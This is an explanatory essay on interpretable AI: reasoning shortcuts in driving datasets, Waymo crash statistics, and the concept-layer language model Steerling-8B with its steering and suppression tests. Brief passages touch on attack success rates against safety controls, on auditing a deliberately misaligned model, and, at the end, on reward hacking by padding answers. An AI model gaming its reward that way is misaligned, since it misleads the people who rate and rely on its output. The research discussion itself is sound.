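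The number of shortcuts grows quickly with the number of concepts. Marconato and colleagues also consider a version with a third concept, "green light", in which only one of the eight combinations means go. Each of the other seven can map to any of those seven, which gives 7⁷ possible maps. One of these is correct, so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. More training images of the same kind do not remove any of them, because every shortcut gives the right action for all eight combinations.

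These counts assume that the network can use the whole image for every concept. If the "pedestrian" output could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" output only on red lights, the two-concept task would have no shortcuts. Designers can arrange this for a task such as adding two handwritten digits, where each digit has its own picture and the network can process each picture separately, but a street scene is a single image that isn't already divided by concept.

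The rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, but breaking this symmetry would not remove every shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. A network that reports "red light" for everything that means stop, however, merges three situations into one instead of swapping the two concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) gives the exact condition for yes-or-no concepts: symmetry explains all the alternatives only if they form an affine coset, a type of set whose size is always a power of two. Three combinations mean stop, so the simplified task fails this condition.

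### Results on BDD-OIA

Researchers use BDD-OIA, a dataset of frames from real driving videos, to study this problem outside toy examples. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the dataset as having about 16,000 frames for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 yes-or-no concepts that explain them.

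Under the rules, the car must stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. It may turn left if, for example, there is a left-turn lane and no obstacle or solid line. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) confirms that models on this dataset commonly confuse pedestrians with red lights.

The actions contain far too little information to determine the concepts. Four yes-or-no actions have at most 16 combinations, while 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million. Many of those cannot occur on a real road, but the rest still far outnumber the action combinations.

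Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how well a model's concepts matched the annotations. They used DeepProbLog, which combines a network with probabilistic logic, and annotated 126 training images with all 21 concepts. One version of the model did not use these annotations, a second trained on them before learning from the actions, and a third used them as prototypes, or reference examples for each concept.

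| Model | Concept F1 (1 is perfect) | Concept collapse (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and action labels only | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Trained first on the 126 images | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Prototypes from the 126 images | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 0.35 ± 0.11 |

F1 combines the share of reported concepts that are right with the share of true concepts that the model reports. If both shares are 16%, F1 is 0.16. Collapse is the share of possible concept combinations that the model never reports. In the two-concept example, a model that reports a red light whatever the reason for stopping uses two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. A model that completely swaps the two concepts uses all four combinations, so its collapse is 0 and this measure can't detect the swap.

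Prototypes clearly reduced collapse, but the gain in F1 was small compared with the spread of the results. Even the best model's concepts were mostly wrong, so an engineer could not use them to check a plan or explain a decision.

Some of the error may come from the annotations, which record reasons for an action. A pedestrian who is visible on the pavement but irrelevant to the car may therefore be labelled absent, and a network that detected that pedestrian would be marked wrong. The rules are also imperfect. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that the stop rule agreed with the stop labels 97.1% of the time in a six-concept version of the dataset.

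### Remedies tested through 2026

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts, but in the worst case every combination needs a label, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut on the rest. Marconato and colleagues note that a foundation model could supply the labels cheaply, but it makes mistakes on basic concepts.

Prototypes need fewer labels. The network turns each image into a vector and compares it with a prototype for each value of a concept, which is the average vector of the labelled examples with that value. The probability of a value is proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the squared distance to its prototype. An image at a squared distance of 1 from the "pedestrian" prototype and 3 from the "no pedestrian" prototype gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, of containing a pedestrian. The network would have to place pedestrians closer to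 the examples of red lights than to other pedestrians to swap the two concepts.

With one labelled image for each digit, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96 on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Their guarantee assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is far more plausible for images of the same digit than for driving scenes that share a reason to stop.

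They also found that an ordinary model's concepts got worse as they added driving images without concept labels, even though it still trained on the annotated images. The action labels increasingly outweighed the few concept labels, and a model can match the action labels using either correct concepts or shortcuts. The prototype model remained stable with the added images.

Another approach is to add a rule that a light can't be red and green at once. A network that reads pedestrians as red lights will then break the rule whenever a pedestrian crosses on green. This works only if the training data include such scenes and the network recognizes the green light. Adding a second task can help in the same way. A few ambulance examples in the training set would expose the swap, because the two readings lead to different actions.

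Marconato and colleagues reviewed ten remedies for shortcuts in the August 2026 version of their overview. Researchers had tested four of them on BDD-OIA: labelled concepts, prototypes, concepts inferred from the action, and a penalty that encourages the model to use all the concepts. None of the four prevented every shortcut. The other six, including extra rules and extra tasks, had no results on this dataset.

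Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encoded rules and constraints in a single matrix and found that how designers connect the rules to the network strongly affects how well shortcuts can be reduced. *Soft Ontology Priors*, from October of that year, adds expert knowledge about traffic as a preference for some concept combinations over others, but still says that a single stop-or-go label barely constrains the six concepts.

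If designers cannot remove the shortcuts, they can try to detect them. One way is to train several models that all choose the right actions and compare their concepts. If one model predicts a pedestrian where another predicts a red light, the correct actions do not determine which concept is right, and the system can treat it as unknown. The BEARS method builds on this idea. Agreement is less informative, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

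The problem is most serious when nobody labels the concepts directly. A company that labels pedestrians and traffic lights in its training data is much less exposed to it, and a lidar sensor measures distance regardless of what a network has learned. The BDD-OIA results therefore show the risk of learning named concepts from actions and rules alone, but they do not estimate how often commercial cars mistake pedestrians for red lights.

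### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers. In September, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

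These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance could shift the 82% reduction by only two or three percentage points, so the main uncertainty is whether the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions where Waymo drives.

The crash figures don't establish that named variables make driving safer, because they compare Waymo with human drivers, not with another design. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Thirumalai told Axios that the cars' view of the road was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them missing. If Waymo has fewer crashes than a camera-only fleet, the sensors could explain the whole difference. The fleets also operate in different areas, and Waymo's software kept changing while its cars accumulated the miles.

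A failure by one of Waymo's cars would not be clear evidence against named variables either. Suppose a car drove into a closed lane. If its description of the scene omitted the closure, perception failed, and an end-to-end network with the same sensors might have missed it too. If the description included the closure, the fault lies in the planning or validation layer. A readable layer should help investigators tell these cases apart, which is the part of the repair claim that a hybrid can still support.

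A controlled comparison would use the same sensors, maps, training data and roads, and change only what passes between perception and planning. The eye-scan researchers made a similar comparison on their original scanner and found no loss of accuracy. Waymo's internal tests of end-to-end systems may have been similar too, but the company has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell how its structured layer affects performance.

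Such a test would be slow on public roads. At Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, each design would need roughly 36 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting that one had twice the crash rate of the other. Detecting a rate 25% higher would take about 400 million miles per design. Simulation is much cheaper, but the simulated traffic has to react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, as Waymo points out, the other vehicles don't react, so a design that brakes late could hit a vehicle whose driver would have moved out of the way on a real road.

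## A language model with a concept layer

Engineers can list most of what matters on a road, but a language model may have to write about tenancy law, chemistry or cricket, and no team could list all the concepts it needs and label its training text by hand. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. It has a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts just before the output, and software extracted and labelled nearly all of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report published in June, describes the model fully.

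Earlier language models with concept layers were much smaller or were built for narrower tasks. In 2025 Chung-En Sun and colleagues built one for tasks such as sorting news stories, using concepts that ChatGPT proposed for each task. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues extended concept bottlenecks from classifiers to models that generate data, and added unnamed concepts for whatever the named ones missed. Steerling also combines named and unnamed concepts.

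### Extracting and labelling the concepts

Guide Labs started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, research papers and code, and split them into 44 million short passages. The language model Mistral Small gave each passage ten to fifteen tags, such as "pokemon-battles" or "how-to", which produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and added about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, for a final list of 33,732 concepts.

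A small network then learned to assign these concepts and labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. By a rough calculation, this took about 2% as much computation as training Steerling. Annotation is therefore a minor problem here, although it limits concept lists for birds and X-rays.

The network's labels are rough, however, averaging 2.94 on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present in a passage and 3 means moderately present. The same model, Mistral Small, proposed the tags, helped filter the clusters, wrote the names and scored the results. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples from the earlier stages.

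Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in a concept's passages. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names scored 3.98 out of 5, other annotators' names scored 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. These results are good evidence that the list is readable, but the study did not test whether the numbers inside Steerling correspond to the names.

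### How the contributions add up

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right. For each blank, its main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary model calculates the score of every possible token (a word or piece of a word) directly from h. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

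The known part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by that concept's activation. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, and each activation is between 0 and 1. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever is left. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for any one token.

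The labels mark which concepts occur in a passage, but not where. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − activation) over all tokens in the passage. If a concept has an activation of 0.5 at one token, 0.2 at another and 0 elsewhere, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Other training terms train the unknown part to reproduce what the named concepts leave out, and penalize overlap between the unknown part and the named concepts.

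A token's score is the product of h with that token's own vector, so each concept contributes a separate amount. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula:

contribution = activation × (concept vector · token vector).

Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096 and the text reads "The landlord kept my ___". The candidates are "deposit", with the vector (2, 1), and "keys", with (1, 2). The concept "tenancy law" has the vector (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so it adds 0.9 × (2 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 3.6 to the score for "deposit".

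| Part of h | Score for "deposit" | Score for "keys" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law: 0.9 × (2, 0) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Informal tone: 0.5 × (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| An unknown concept: 0.8 × (1, 1) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Residual: (0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.4 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

If these are the only candidates, a difference of 1.7 gives "deposit" a probability of about 85%. Setting "tenancy law" to zero changes the scores to 2.8 and 2.9, and the probability falls to 47.5%. A reader can calculate this from the table without running the model again.

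But the three parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as the remainder, and the finished model gives the same scores as it would if h went straight to the output. An engineer could call a random vector "tenancy law", split h into a multiple of that vector and a remainder, and calculate the vector's contribution just as exactly. The split is informative only if the named part accounts for much of the prediction and the names are right. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts of an image classifier with random strings, the classifier still identified most images. Guide Labs does not report a similar control.

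### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures the share of a score that comes from concepts as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|).

The concept share, which counts both named and unnamed concepts, averages 87.6% for the finished model, leaving 12.4% for the residual. The company gives no separate figure for the named concepts, so their share could be anything from almost zero to almost 88%. In tests on a smaller model, giving the unnamed concepts more capacity raised the concept share from about 80% to about 90%. A high concept share may therefore mean only that the unnamed concepts contribute more.

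People can identify what some of the unnamed concepts mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode. But people had to work out those meanings after training, as they would with an ordinary model.

A part's share of the score can also differ greatly from its influence on the choice of word. In the example, the residual makes up only 1.5% of the score for "deposit" by this measure, but it supplies 0.4 of the 1.7 difference between the two words' scores, or 24%, and the choice depends on that difference. The unknown concept makes up 36% of the score but has no effect on the choice, because it adds the same amount to both words. It would be more useful to report how much of the difference between likely words comes from the named concepts alone.

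It is unclear how much Steerling needs its residual. Guide Labs found in February that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the researchers trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, and guessing gives 25%. The residual may matter mostly during training, or benchmarks may be too coarse to show what it does in the finished model.

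The first version of the design, which Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025, had no residual. Guide Labs added one, in effect a side channel, because the model was much less capable without it, even though the addition reduced interpretability.

### Accuracy with unequal and equal compute

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, taking those models' scores from their developers' reports. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

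| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

The six models average 57.8%, and Steerling scores about 6 percentage points, or 11%, lower. This roughly matches the company's summary that Steerling comes within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling scores 23% lower than OLMo 2, the best of the six.

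These figures cannot isolate the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because the models also differ in compute, training text and design. More compute usually makes a model better, so Steerling might have trailed by 6 points even without the concept layer. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during a final stage of training with more mathematics and code. That improvement added more than 4 points to its average.

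Another choice unrelated to the concepts hurt the model. During the main training run, the researchers gradually increased the share of text they blanked out to about 80%. Performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by roughly a quarter from its peak. The final stage raised the score above that peak, but Steerling still scored 46.4%, while the four strongest peers scored between 63.7% and 65.9%.

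For a fair comparison, Ismail and colleagues trained models with and without the layer on the same data and with the same compute. They did this at three sizes for both ordinary and diffusion language models. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same with the layer as without it, and they called the small drop a "fixed tax".

The technical report repeats the comparison with four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets. The budgets only partly match, running from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations without the layer and from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ with it. Guide Labs started at a higher budget with the layer because the layer takes up most of the parameters in very small models, as much as 89% in the smallest.

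| Type of model | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

These percentages follow from the exponents the researchers fitted to the losses. Taken literally, they mean that models with the layer benefit more from additional compute. Guide Labs gives a less flattering explanation, which is probably right. The concept list is too big for the smallest models with the layer, so they perform unusually badly, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look bigger.

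The company's "small, fixed" offset refers to these exponents, not to a measured constant loss of accuracy, and the effect of a difference in exponents grows with compute. The report also gives no figure for how much the layer raises the loss at equal compute. The sweeps make a large penalty unlikely at the sizes tested, but Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweeps. The series has no 8-billion-parameter model without the layer for comparison. Training one would be expensive, since Steerling's main run took 320 GPUs about 21 days.

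A small loss of accuracy at that size would still be unsurprising, because the layer adds only about 4% to the parameters and the residual lets it pass on all the information in h. The small loss is therefore weak evidence of how much a strict bottleneck would reduce accuracy.

### Steering towards a concept and suppressing one

Steering means changing a concept's strength while the model writes. To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to h in several layers of the main network, before the concept layer. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. A language model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well the text read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

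A later test on 72 concepts compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt. It scored both qualities from 0 to 2.

| Model and method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final training stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Before the final training stage, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Before the final training stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After the final training stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 |

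Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Before the final stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such changes from the model's earlier training, and added four short phases of practice with them. The layer's simple arithmetic was therefore not enough to make the model controllable, and the company had to train that ability separately. It did not report how well prompting worked afterwards.

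There is less evidence that suppression works. These scores cover only attempts to strengthen a concept, and Nguyen illustrates suppression with a prompt about a landlord who kept a deposit but doesn't count how often the method works. Subtracting a concept's contribution can also raise the scores of unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" scored higher because the concept had been lowering their scores. The researchers now subtract only the positive contributions and also push the earlier layers away from the concept.

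Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports the most practical result. On prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that covers subjects such as weapons and self-harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 80% to 29%. But the researchers combined suppression with a second method, which copies the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model's response. The company does not report the effect of suppression alone, so the result does not show that removing a concept removes a behaviour.

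It also gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts, and a model that refused every prompt would produce no harmful responses but be useless. The comparison model, a LLaMA that the researchers fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, produced more harmful responses than Steerling did with both controls. But it started from a different base model, so this is weak evidence that editing concepts works better than fine-tuning.

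Guide Labs calls the 80% and 29% figures attack success rates, but it does not describe attackers adapting their prompts to its controls. It also reports no test with a planted shortcut or a deliberate change in the type of text. On unseen passages from its validation data, Steerling scored a passage with a given concept higher for that concept than a passage without it 96.2% of the time. This supports the recovery claim for familiar text, although the right answers came from the automatic labels. The exclusion and stability claims remain largely untested for this model.

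### Whether the labels drive the output

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions, because training and inspection use the same signal.

The technical report separates two requirements. Causal faithfulness means that a concept's number affects the output as stated. This holds at the last step, because the concept's contribution is one of the terms added to produce the score. Semantic faithfulness means that the concept's name describes what the number contains. The report acknowledges that this can fail through leakage. In its example, a number labeled "sports" also carries information about gender, so the calculated contribution is correct but the explanation is incomplete.

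This answers the objection as the post states it, but leaves a more serious version unanswered. The concept layer comes after 32 layers of ordinary computation, which may already have determined the answer. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the highest-ranked concepts in the reply included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". Those names accurately describe the reply but don't explain why the model advised against the idea.

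Tests of whether the concepts mean what their names say are encouraging but limited. Mistral Small rated how well each sampled concept's name matched the tokens whose scores the concept raised most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic and 4 means that most fit. Like Valentin's regression tests, the training penalty for overlap between known and unknown concepts detects only linear relationships.

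An experiment on a smaller model showed that a model can predict text equally well with much less meaningful concepts. Early in training, the researchers often replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels. When they kept doing this half the time, the score for the match between concept names and tokens rose to about 3.7. When they gradually stopped, it stayed near 2.6. Steerling kept its score of 3.77 after the researchers phased out the replacements during its final stage of training, so the order of training seems to matter.

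Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models learn named concepts more reliably and separate them more cleanly, and that more training text brings the concepts closer to human meanings. Many researchers expect the opposite from larger models. If the result holds up, it is a good reason to build concepts into training from the start. But Guide Labs chose the measures itself, and they do not test whether the names explain a model's decisions.

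All the performance and steering results above come from the developer, Guide Labs. Outsiders can examine the model because the company released its weights. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running it on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer. Without retraining the model, others could measure the known part's share or test suppression on harmless prompts.

### Reading ordinary models afterwards

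The main alternative is to train a language model in the usual way, then interpret its internal numbers, called activations. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged and works on existing models. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Guide Labs objects that training the autoencoder from different random starting values produces different dictionaries, and that nothing guarantees the model uses the features.

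Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method, in which researchers train Claude, the company's language model, to translate its activations into readable text. The autoencoder's compressed form is a written explanation, which has an advantage over a fixed list of 33,732 concepts because it can describe things that aren't on the list.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether natural-language explanations of a model's activations help AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the explanations did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This test is closer to a real safety task than checking whether a concept's name fits its most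 likely words.

A fluent description of an activation can be wrong about what the model is doing, so it has to be checked by experiment. In Steerling, each concept's contribution has a known effect on the final score. But Steerling's unknown concepts also need interpretation afterwards, so the two approaches could work together. A useful comparison would give investigators the same hidden fault in a Steerling model and an ordinary one, then measure how often they found it and whether their repair worked.

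A narrower proposal is to learn causal representations only of human preferences and train the rest of the model end-to-end. Suppose people prefer longer answers because those answers usually contain more useful detail. A system that learns from their ratings may reward length itself, and a language model can then earn a higher reward by padding its answers. A causal variable for useful detail should stay the same when someone adds padding, and researchers could check this by asking people to rate answers with and without it. This would need far fewer variables than a general concept list. But the labels would still come from people's imperfect ratings, because nobody can measure a preference directly in the way that Gamella and colleagues could measure the angle of a polariser.
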